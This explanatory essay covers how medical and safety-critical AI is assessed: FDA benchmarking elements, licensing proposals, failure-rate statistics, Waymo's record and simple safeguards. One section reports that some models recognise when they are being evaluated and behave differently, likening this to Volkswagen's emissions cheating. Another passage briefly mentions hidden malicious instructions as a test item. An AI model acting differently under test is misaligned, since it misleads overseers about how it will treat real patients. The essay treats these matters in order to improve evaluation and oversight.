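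A system's ability to recognise cases it can't handle can also be measured. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and reports 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the success rate, but that confidence can't help anyone decide which cases need a doctor. A second system also gets 900 right. It reports 99% confidence in 880 cases, of which 871 are right, and 24% confidence in the other 120, of which 29 are right. If it passes those 120 to a doctor, it makes nine errors in the 880 cases it keeps. The second system has better *discrimination*, the ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. Among models released up to mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved. Discrimination had improved on customer-service tasks but not noticeably on general-assistant tasks, where it was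 worse in some of the newest models.

Reliability is separate from competence because a competent system may still fail too often. A competence test can show that a system is able to find and use a kidney test result, but measuring how often it fails to do so requires a long record of its performance.

### Working back from failures to abilities

An assessor can derive the abilities a function requires from the list of ways it can fail. For each failure, the assessor works out what the system must notice, know, calculate or do to avoid it, then writes a test case that a system without that ability would get wrong. An ability is a *core competence* if lacking it would lead to severe harm, or to harm that nobody else would notice in time.

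Here is how this might look for a system that renews prescriptions without a doctor:

| Failure | Ability that would prevent it | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Renews metformin although the patient's kidneys have deteriorated | Find the relevant result and apply the limit | The latest result, 27, appears only in a hospital letter |
| Renews metformin without a recent kidney test | Notice missing information and refer the patient | The last test was three years ago |
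| Misses a dangerous interaction | Ask what else the patient takes | The patient mentions a new drug only if asked |
| Processes a routine request during an emergency | Recognise danger signs and escalate | A patient renewing blood-pressure tablets mentions chest pain |
| Repeats a dosing error in the record | Check units and notice implausible values | The record lists a thyroid drug in milligrams instead of micrograms |
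| Renews an excluded drug | Keep to its permitted cases under pressure | The patient insists that a doctor has already approved an opioid |
| Refuses a valid renewal | Tell a harmless oddity from a reason to refuse | The pharmacy has switched an epilepsy drug to another brand name |

The last row matters because a patient who runs out of an epilepsy drug may have a seizure.

Each core competence needs its own pass mark. If five cases in a 200-case test involve missing information, a system that fails all five can still score 97.5%. But separate pass marks also make a good system more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of seven parts, it has only a 70% chance of passing all seven, so each part needs enough cases to make such failures unlikely.

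Some failures don't correspond to any of the system's abilities. The system can't renew anything during a server outage, and it may not be able to tell that someone has stolen a patient's identity. These failures require backups and identity checks. The list will also omit anything the assessor didn't imagine, so a row should be added after each incident or near miss in use.

### The FDA's ten elements

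The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which contains the risk grid for generative AI devices, also outlines a competency assessment. Regulators have traditionally tested medical software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical." Doctors also meet far more situations than any examiner could test, so the FDA drew inspiration from how medicine trains and credentials them.

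The first part of the assessment is benchmarking, which means running the device through standard tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a company would choose according to the device's purpose and risk:

| Element | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | Time taken to escalate as a case develops, false reassurance, and escalating too much or too little |
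| Staying in scope | Manipulation, malicious instructions hidden in inputs, gradual drift in long conversations, and refusing legitimate requests |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, overlooked diagnoses and settling on an answer too early |
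| Quantitative analysis | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Suiting the patient's understanding, empathy, coercive language and encouraging users to trust the device too much |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, reworded questions, reordered information and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
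| Conduct as an agent | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

The last element applies only to devices that act as agents. Most of a conventional written examination would fall under clinical knowledge, with some diagnosis and arithmetic. The FDA's list is much broader and covers every row of the renewal table in general terms. It also suggests failures the table omits, such as misunderstanding a patient with a strong accent.

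Hall Render reports that companies would settle the scope of testing, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the acceptance criteria in advance. According to Innolitics, the judges, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025) divides evaluation into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by other models, and describes a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. An AI judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply. But models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so commercial independence is not enough, and clinicians should grade a sample of the same answers as a check.

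Lenz, a regulatory specialist, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation amount to the verification and validation that device makers already do, so the new names may only cause confusion. More seriously, she observes that acceptance criteria should come from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA doesn't explain how to write those for a device whose outputs vary. Working back from failures would partly fill this gap, because it produces specific requirements, such as referring any metformin patient without a recent kidney test. It doesn't settle what share of those patients the device must refer.

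### Testing the finished device

Wilson Sonsini explains that the FDA would assess the whole configured system, not just the foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath). If the software retrieves only the past year's records, the model won't receive a kidney test from 14 months ago, however accurate its information about metformin is.

The device may use different models for different questions. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when the model's biology safeguards flag a query, an older model, Opus 5, can answer it instead. A company that builds a medical device on Fable 5.2 has to configure this fallback, and some of its patients' questions might then go to a model that scored differently on the tests.

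Suppliers also update their models. The FDA is considering whether companies should repeat the original benchmarks on a schedule and after each significant change. It proposes a voluntary file in which a model's developer could give the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from and how the model fails on medical questions. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications, but they would still have to test their own devices.

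Like the risk grid, this is not policy, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance came several years later.

### Five ways to confirm competence in the clinic

Benchmarks can't show how a device performs with real patients and busy staff, so the second part of the assessment is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, which Innolitics lists in increasing order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device. For a renewal system, they might work as follows:

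1. **Retrospective evaluation.** Assessors run the system on last year's requests. The records are real, but the system can't ask last year's patients any questions.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The system processes today's requests alongside the staff, who never see its answers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it runs in a live workflow without affecting care. It therefore can't reveal whether staff would rely on it too much.
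3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients, including one who mentions chest pain only in passing. This tests the system's questioning and escalation without endangering anyone.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge how the system handled real cases, and may or may not know which decisions were the system's.
5. **A prospective study.** Researchers follow patients from the start, sometimes after assigning them at random to the system or to usual care. This is the best way to find out whether patients fare better, but also the slowest and most expensive.

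The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. A tool that suggests a cream for poison ivy might need only retrospective evaluation, whereas a system that renews prescriptions on its own would justify much more extensive evaluation. The agency also asks how many cases each type of evaluation needs, which clinicians to compare a device with, and whether to judge the device alone or together with its user.

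Another of its questions is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests only one fixed version and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allows this exchange for some devices, but says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

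The exchange is reasonable in low-stakes settings. But renewing a prescription without a kidney test can do serious harm before anyone notices. Monitoring would catch such errors in time only if clinicians regularly reviewed a sample of the system's decisions, which is one of the methods the FDA describes.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some researchers would take the comparison with doctors further. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that the rules for medical devices suit narrow tools and come under strain when one model can attempt almost any medical task. They propose licensing AI instead. A summary by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the parallels:

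| Stage | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before a licence | A degree, national examinations and supervised training | Tests of defined competencies, then a supervised "residency" in an accredited health system |
| Scope of practice | Permitted services, patients and independence | Permitted functions, patients and independence |
| Local permission | A hospital grants and suspends privileges | A hospital committee checks the system on site and can switch it off |
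| Continuing oversight | Further education and reassessment | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A medical board can fine, suspend or retrain | A digital board can require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence |

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (April 2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, makes a more specific proposal. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman applied it to a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialist examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would be licensed for a year or two to do defined work in that setting, such as taking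 histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing.

The median is a higher bar than human candidates face, since many doctors pass with scores below it. It is also awkward to apply, because candidates for Step 1 have received only a pass or a fail since 2022. The examiners would have to calculate and release a median.

The best reason to require such a broad examination for such a narrow licence is that a system needs broad knowledge to recognise a case outside its scope. A system that only takes histories still needs to know that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack. But the examination should supplement tests of the licensed function, because a system could pass it and still be poor at taking histories.

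The two proposals differ from the FDA's approach in what they test. Under the plan by Bressman and colleagues, developers would obtain a licence for the base model (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*). The supervised period and the hospital's own checks would have to catch problems that a particular device introduces. Bergman's example involves a specific model in a specific clinic, and he told Penn LDI that clinical risk arises where people deploy a system. He cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and performed much worse than its developer had reported.

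### Objections to licensing

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome the 2025 proposal's flexibility but argue that it leaves critical details unresolved. Their editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, ran alongside the proposal in the same journal.

One open question is how a licensing body would identify the specific harms a model could do, before the model reaches patients. The comparison with doctors is weak here because a model's mistake can recur in every clinic that uses it. Withdrawing the licence is also harder. Suspending a doctor removes one person from work, but suspending a model might close hundreds of rural clinics that have no one else, so a regulator could be slow to act.

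Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that some central regulation will probably still be necessary, and doubt that medical boards could acquire the expertise to judge AI. Both proposals partly accept the need for central regulation. Bressman's group would create a federal licensing board, keep the FDA's role before release and leave discipline to state medical boards. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, wants states to regulate instead. Its *Clinical AI Services Act* would have them license autonomous AI as a new class of healthcare provider and treat its work as a professional service, not as a federally regulated device.

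A national test seems more sensible than fifty state ones, because the model is the same in every state. But a national body can't know whether one clinic's records are complete, so local checks would still be needed. State medical boards have not yet settled on a position. The FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* describes a group that will draft recommendations, particularly on AI that works with little or no supervision by doctors.

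Liability is also unresolved. Under the 2025 plan, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when a system has a restricted licence or performs a riskier function, and developers would become liable as the system gains independence in less risky functions. This assigns responsibility roughly to whoever has control. However, a clinician who supervises hundreds of AI consultations a day might be blamed for errors they had no real chance to prevent. The threat of losing a licence also gives a doctor a personal reason to be careful. With AI, that threat can only influence the companies involved, so it will work best if they bear the cost of a lost licence.

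Other critics question whether cognitive tests measure medical practice. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports on an article Emanuel co-wrote, which argues that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that he didn't think performing a diagnostic test was the practice of medicine. This is a good objection to licensing an AI "doctor", but a weak one to letting AI perform one defined function.

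### How a perfect examination score can mislead

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found in 2023 that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the passing mark on USMLE practice material. This did not make doctors redundant, partly because an exam score is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person.

A system may score well on an examination because the questions were in its training data. Suppose it could answer 70% of the questions without having seen them, but 40% of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If it has memorised all of those, it will score 40% + (60% × 70%) = 82%. Assessors can check for this by changing a detail that reverses the right answer. If they raise a patient's kidney function result from 27 to 72, a system that has memorised the original question may still advise against metformin. Assessors can also keep their questions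 secret. The FDA asks whether independent organisations should hold private test sets, since public ones leak, become too easy to distinguish good systems from better ones, and often fail to represent real patients.

Wrong answer keys distort scores in both directions. A review of a widely used customer-service test found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key loses a mark and looks overconfident. A perfect score on such a test would be a bad sign, because the agent would have to match the key's wrong answers.

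AI systems also have uneven abilities. Anthropic reports that, with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On a test of reading graphs, the same two models scored 44.8% and 64.4%. A hospital that chose between them by their exam scores would consider them nearly equal, even if the job was mainly reading graphs of patients' test results.

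Examinations work reasonably well for people because the abilities they test tend to go together with abilities they don't test. Examiners can assume that a medical graduate will give the same answer to a reworded question, will notice a missing page, and won't obey an instruction a stranger typed into a patient's letter. They can't assume any of this about an AI system. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models handled software failures well but did poorly when the same request was reworded. This is the best argument for the breadth of the FDA's list, which includes several abilities that no medical school would think to test.

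Examinations are still useful because they are inexpensive and allow comparisons between systems, and a low score is a good reason to stop the assessment. A high score is much weaker evidence because so many systems now achieve one.

### Testing on real work

An alternative is to give the system actual jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as designing a building, editing audio or analysing data, mostly from professionals who had already completed them for clients. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the original brief and files, and three human evaluators decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The researchers kept 230 of the projects private to prevent leaks.

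The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper projects. The failures were often basic. Across the agents, 17.6% of submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Many agents couldn't check their own work and fix mistakes. Few examiners would think to test whether a system opens a file before sending it to a client, as a professional would.

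By November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose much less, from 65.6% to 74.2%. Exam scores can therefore overstate practical ability and also understate how much it has improved.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring rules for each project, but found that work could satisfy every rule and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement, on which evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The FDA's plan to set scoring rules in advance could have the same problem with open-ended medical advice. Rules set in advance do make it harder for a company to excuse a bad result afterwards, so assessors might do best to use them for the core competencies and add an overall judgement by clinicians.

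The index is a limited guide to delegation. It leaves out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, which excludes most of medicine. The 41.3% is also an average over 23 categories of work, so an agent might be excellent at designing logos and very poor at architecture. The score doesn't reward an agent for recognizing its limits either. An agent that admits it can't finish a project gets the same mark as one that confidently delivers a corrupted file, although the admission does the client much less harm.

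For a renewal system, the closest equivalent to the index is shadow deployment on real requests. Like any pilot, though, it may include few or none of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Assessors therefore need invented cases to test for rare dangers they can name, and real work to find problems nobody thought to test for.

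## Failure rates: how much testing is enough

A system that can find and apply a kidney test result may still overlook one result in 200. Finding that out requires testing it on many cases. A few thousand trials are enough to detect fairly common failures. The rarest failures would take more trials than anyone could run, so confidence has to come partly from other evidence.

### The rule of three

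Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every use, and no use affects another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" usually means a chance below 5%, so the borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

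**p ≈ 3/n.**

Under the *rule of three*, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 renewals, a system has to handle 3,000 without failing. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

A 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that a system that passed meets the limit. If companies submit 990 systems that are just over the limit and ten that are flawless, the ten will pass along with about 50 of the others, so most of the systems that pass will be over the limit.

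A clean run is also a harsh test for systems that do meet the limit:

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 95% |

A system that fails half as often as the limit allows would usually be rejected. The tester can make this less likely by planning a longer test that allows some failures. Supporting the same limit takes about 4,700 trials with one failure allowed and about 6,300 with two. The tester has to choose the plan before starting. A company that tests 14 slightly different versions, each failing once in 1,000 uses, has a 51% chance that at least one completes 3,000 trials without a failure, and it could then publish only that result.

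### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic fault is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting a rate that low takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem famous among engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they noted that few budgets allow for more than ten copies.

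*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates how likely a system is to keep working when the only evidence is t hours without a failure. Under the paper's model of ignorance, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s), which is 50% when s equals t. A 50% chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. This is a third of the rule-of-three figure because a 50% chance is a much weaker requirement than 95% confidence.

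Finding and fixing faults during testing isn't enough, because progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

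Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the same one-in-a-billion requirement after 16 days of testing. The reactor's steam valve is a function of this kind. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands would take 30,000 simulated emergencies. At ten minutes each, a hundred copies of the system could complete them in about two days. Confidence in the result then depends on whether the simulator can be trusted. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers make enormous test runs practical, but that confidence is then limited by how far the test equipment and the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

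### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the same equation to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test-driving before putting the cars on sale.

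Ten years later, driving enough miles is no longer the obstacle. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and its safety data page gives 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the total must have passed 275 million in early July. But Waymo drove most of these miles after its cars had gone into service, so Kalra and Paddock were right about what could be shown before then.

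The mileage alone is also not enough, because the miles have to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human rate of 1.09 counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one too. With one death the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million.

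Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a failure before they start counting. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes from a seven-month period that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag inflated. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Counting only the Waymo's own errors would give a much lower failure rate than counting every crash, and a regulator might reasonably want both figures.

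Estimating a fleet's death rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, before its rate could be estimated to within 20%. At Waymo's current pace, that would take 44 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

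### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task in a demonstration has shown that it can, but the person who depends on it usually needs it to do so every time. If runs are independent, the two come apart quickly:

| Success on each run | At least one success in eight runs | Success on all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 80% | Over 99.99% | 17% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 66% |
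| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.2% |

The middle column applies to a programmer who runs an agent eight times and keeps whichever version passes the tests. A patient who renews a prescription eight times in two years should look at the last column, because every renewal has to be right. For a 95% chance that all eight are, the system has to get each one right 99.4% of the time.

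In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that tests how reliably a model completes the same task over repeated tries. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard and every try independent, the second figure would have been only 2%. So the model completed some tasks nearly every time and others only about half the time.

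Two later studies looked at what makes agents and chatbots less consistent. Philippe Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), gave 15 models tasks such as writing code, either as one complete instruction or spread over several messages, and repeated each task ten times. Spreading out the instruction cut average performance by 39% and more than doubled the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), Aayush Gupta ran two models through 1,280 episodes of scheduling, travel, shopping and customer-support work. Rewording the requests without changing their meaning lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. If every run had the same independent chance of success, that drop would cut the chance of eight successes in a row from 78% to 36%.

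The models in these studies are now well behind the best, and current ones would surely score higher. But Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models up to mid-2026, still found agents failing tasks they had solved on an earlier run. Repeated runs cost little, so a company that reports only one run per task has chosen not to show whether its agents succeed consistently.

### Trials that repeat one another

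The rule of three assumes independent trials, and test sets for language models often violate this. A company might write 300 cases and have another model reword each one ten times. If the system treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 300, and a run with no failures supports an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. In practice the versions will be partly independent. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per case and r is the correlation between results within a case. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 trials count as about 545.

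Running the same case ten times helps measure consistency, but it gives almost no evidence about cases the tester never wrote. A company with money for 3,000 runs should spend most of it on different cases.

### Tests that do not resemble use

Suppose a renewal system fails on one in 20 patients with kidney disease and never on anyone else. In a general practice where 1% of patients have kidney disease, it fails once in 2,000 renewals, within a limit of one in 1,000. In a kidney clinic where 40% do, the same system fails once in 50. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it from one environment to another.

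The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes three ways a learned system can meet conditions unlike those it was trained on. The training data may have covered some of the intended conditions poorly, some of the data may have come from simulations that differ from reality, or cases that used to be rare may have become common. The last often happens when a medical imaging system is trained at a university hospital and then used at a veterans' hospital. A system may also have learned the wrong cue. One that distinguished dogs from bears turned out to rely on snow in the background, and a test set that also showed bears in snow would not have revealed the error.

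Waymo, for example, compares its driverless cars' crash record with human driving on surface streets only. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles, presumably nearly all on city streets, and that record gave little indication of how they would handle a closed freeway lane.

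A tester who knows which cases are dangerous can run fewer trials by testing only those. Suppose only 1% of prescription renewal requests involve drugs or conditions that could put someone in hospital. If the system handles 3,000 of those without a failure, its failure rate among them is below one in 1,000, so fewer than one in 100,000 of all requests lead to a dangerous failure. Showing this by random sampling would take 300,000 trials. The smaller test is enough only if the tester is right that the other 99% of requests are harmless.

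### Updates

A record of running without failure applies only to the version that was run. When engineers fix a fault, they may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse. They saw no way to be sure of a repair except to run the new version for a long time.

Frequent updates therefore limit how low a failure rate experience can demonstrate. If clinics use a system for 10,000 renewals a day and the supplier updates the model every 30 days, no version handles more than 300,000 cases. Even 300,000 cases without a failure would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. If Waymo changed its software every quarter, each version would drive about 50 million miles, and a quarter without a death would show only that the death rate is below six per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

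Anyone who carries evidence over from one version to the next has to argue that the change was small in the ways that matter. That is often possible for conventional software, because engineers can trace which parts a change affects. Retraining a neural network, however, can slightly alter every number in it, and nobody can yet tell from the numbers alone how its behaviour has changed. The practical substitute is to rerun a large fixed set of cases and investigate every answer that differs.

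### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that engineers had programmed to detect emissions tests and clean up the exhaust only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A language model may come to do something similar without anybody intending it. In 2026, system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, described models that showed signs of recognising when they were being evaluated, and some of them behaved differently when they did.

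If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results don't show how it will behave in use, and running more trials doesn't fix this. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and takes extra care whenever it does. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 show how it normally behaves, so they support a failure rate of at most 1%. The tester doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognised, so can't correct for it. A model could also do worse in tests than in use, if it takes less care over a patient it believes to be fictional.

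How much this matters depends on the function. A renewal system that works from an ordinary patient record has few clues that it is being tested, particularly if testers replay real requests. Elaborate tests that give a model a chance to deceive or sabotage are much easier to spot, and developers rely on them to rule out the worst behaviour. As a check, clinicians can audit a random sample of live decisions and compare the failure rate with the one from testing. If the live rate is clearly higher, the tests understated the risk of failure, whether or not the model recognised them.

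### Evidence from before the test

Airliners rely on control software whose failure could be catastrophic, even though it has not been tested for 340,000 years. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain how the classical method makes this possible. Engineers first examine the design and how it was built until they have good reason to believe it contains no serious faults. Testing then needs to provide much less evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if engineers are 95% confident before testing that there are no serious faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more failure-free hours.

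Most of the confidence comes from what the engineers believed before the test. If they give the system a 95% chance of being faultless, then after 1,000 clean hours the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 is at most about 3.6%, even if a faulty system would have whatever failure rate misleads the tester most. An observer with no prior evidence would put the chance at 91%. But the engineers already believed it was at most 5% before any testing, so the thousand hours lowered their upper bound only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found in 1993 that an observer essentially has to believe in a million clean hours from the start to give them even odds after a thousand hours of testing.

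Bloomfield and Rushby add a step they call *bootstrapping*. A new aircraft type flies relatively few hours in its first year, so its makers initially need confidence only for those hours. A first year without failures then provides evidence for a second year with a larger fleet. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, has objected that this exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider this acceptable, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and only falls afterwards. Their reply works only if the makers' initial confidence is justified, since otherwise the first passengers are being used to test the aircraft.

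Nobody can honestly start from 95% confidence that a language model has no faults, since every model has some. Weaker prior evidence may still count, such as the same system's long clean record in a similar clinic. In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), a report on testing military systems, Porter, McAnally and colleagues suggest gathering more such evidence by treating a system like a medical resident. The system would use its least risky ability under supervision while recording what it would have done with the riskier ones. Its supervisors can compare those records with what happened before they extend its powers.

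### Understanding the design

Tests cover only the cases that somebody ran. To draw conclusions about other cases, an engineer needs to know why the system behaves as it does. Engineers know that a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, because they understand how steel bears a load. Software lacks this continuity, so a program that handles a dose of 40 milligrams may fail at 41. For conventional programs, engineers can make up for this by reading the code or proving things about it. Porter and colleagues note that when a system is a black box, testers can't draw any conclusions about scenarios they haven't tried.

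This route has weaknesses even where it can be used. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. In 2011 they complained that, after twenty years, hardly anyone had collected evidence on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, or on what failure rate a company achieves by following the recommended practices. The classical standard has a good record in aviation, but engineers know less than one might expect about which parts of the standard are responsible for it.

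An AI model could also write the valve's control program before deployment, and engineers could review it, test it and prove it correct as they would any other program. The finished controller would contain no neural network, so the opacity of the model that wrote it would matter much less. This approach suits functions that people can specify exactly, but not ones like judging whether a patient sounds unwell.

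### A simple safeguard beside the model

When engineers can't establish that a component is reliable, they often add a simpler one that can stop it. A prescription renewal system could include a few lines of ordinary code that block any metformin renewal unless the patient's record has a kidney function result of at least 30 from the past year. Applying this rule takes no medical knowledge, and a programmer can check all of the code in an afternoon.

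Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases do not usually add up to one failure in a million. As Littlewood and Strigini explained, a case that defeats one program is probably a hard case, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way round this when the second component is simple enough that it may be perfect. Whether the blocking code contains a fault is settled before any patient arrives, so it can't depend on how hard a particular case is. The chance of a dangerous failure is then at most

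(chance that the model fails on a case) × (chance that the safeguard contains any fault).

If the model fails in one case in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the code is faulty, the product is one in 100,000. Reaching that figure by testing alone would take 300,000 trials, rather than 3,000 trials and an afternoon of checking. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* stresses that this is convenient for an engineer, who needs only arithmetic. But the multiplication is valid only if the assessor's doubts about the two parts are unrelated. If the same person misunderstood the kidney limit when writing both the model's instructions and the blocking code, both will be wrong together.

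Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes the same arrangement for nuclear plants and other dangerous settings under the name "Guardian Angel". The AI is free to optimise in normal conditions, while a conventional system runs in parallel and takes over when the risk rises. The two should not share inputs, because a safeguard that read the same faulty sensor as Boeing's MCAS would have failed to catch its mistakes.

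Some hazards are too hard to describe for a simple safeguard to work. A simple program can check a number in a record, but stopping a car from hitting a child requires recognising the child, which only machine learning currently does well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that safeguards against such hazards must contain AI. They would surround those safeguards with simpler or different systems, ending with one that engineers can verify. The calculation above then no longer fully applies, because nobody can claim that a camera system may be perfect.

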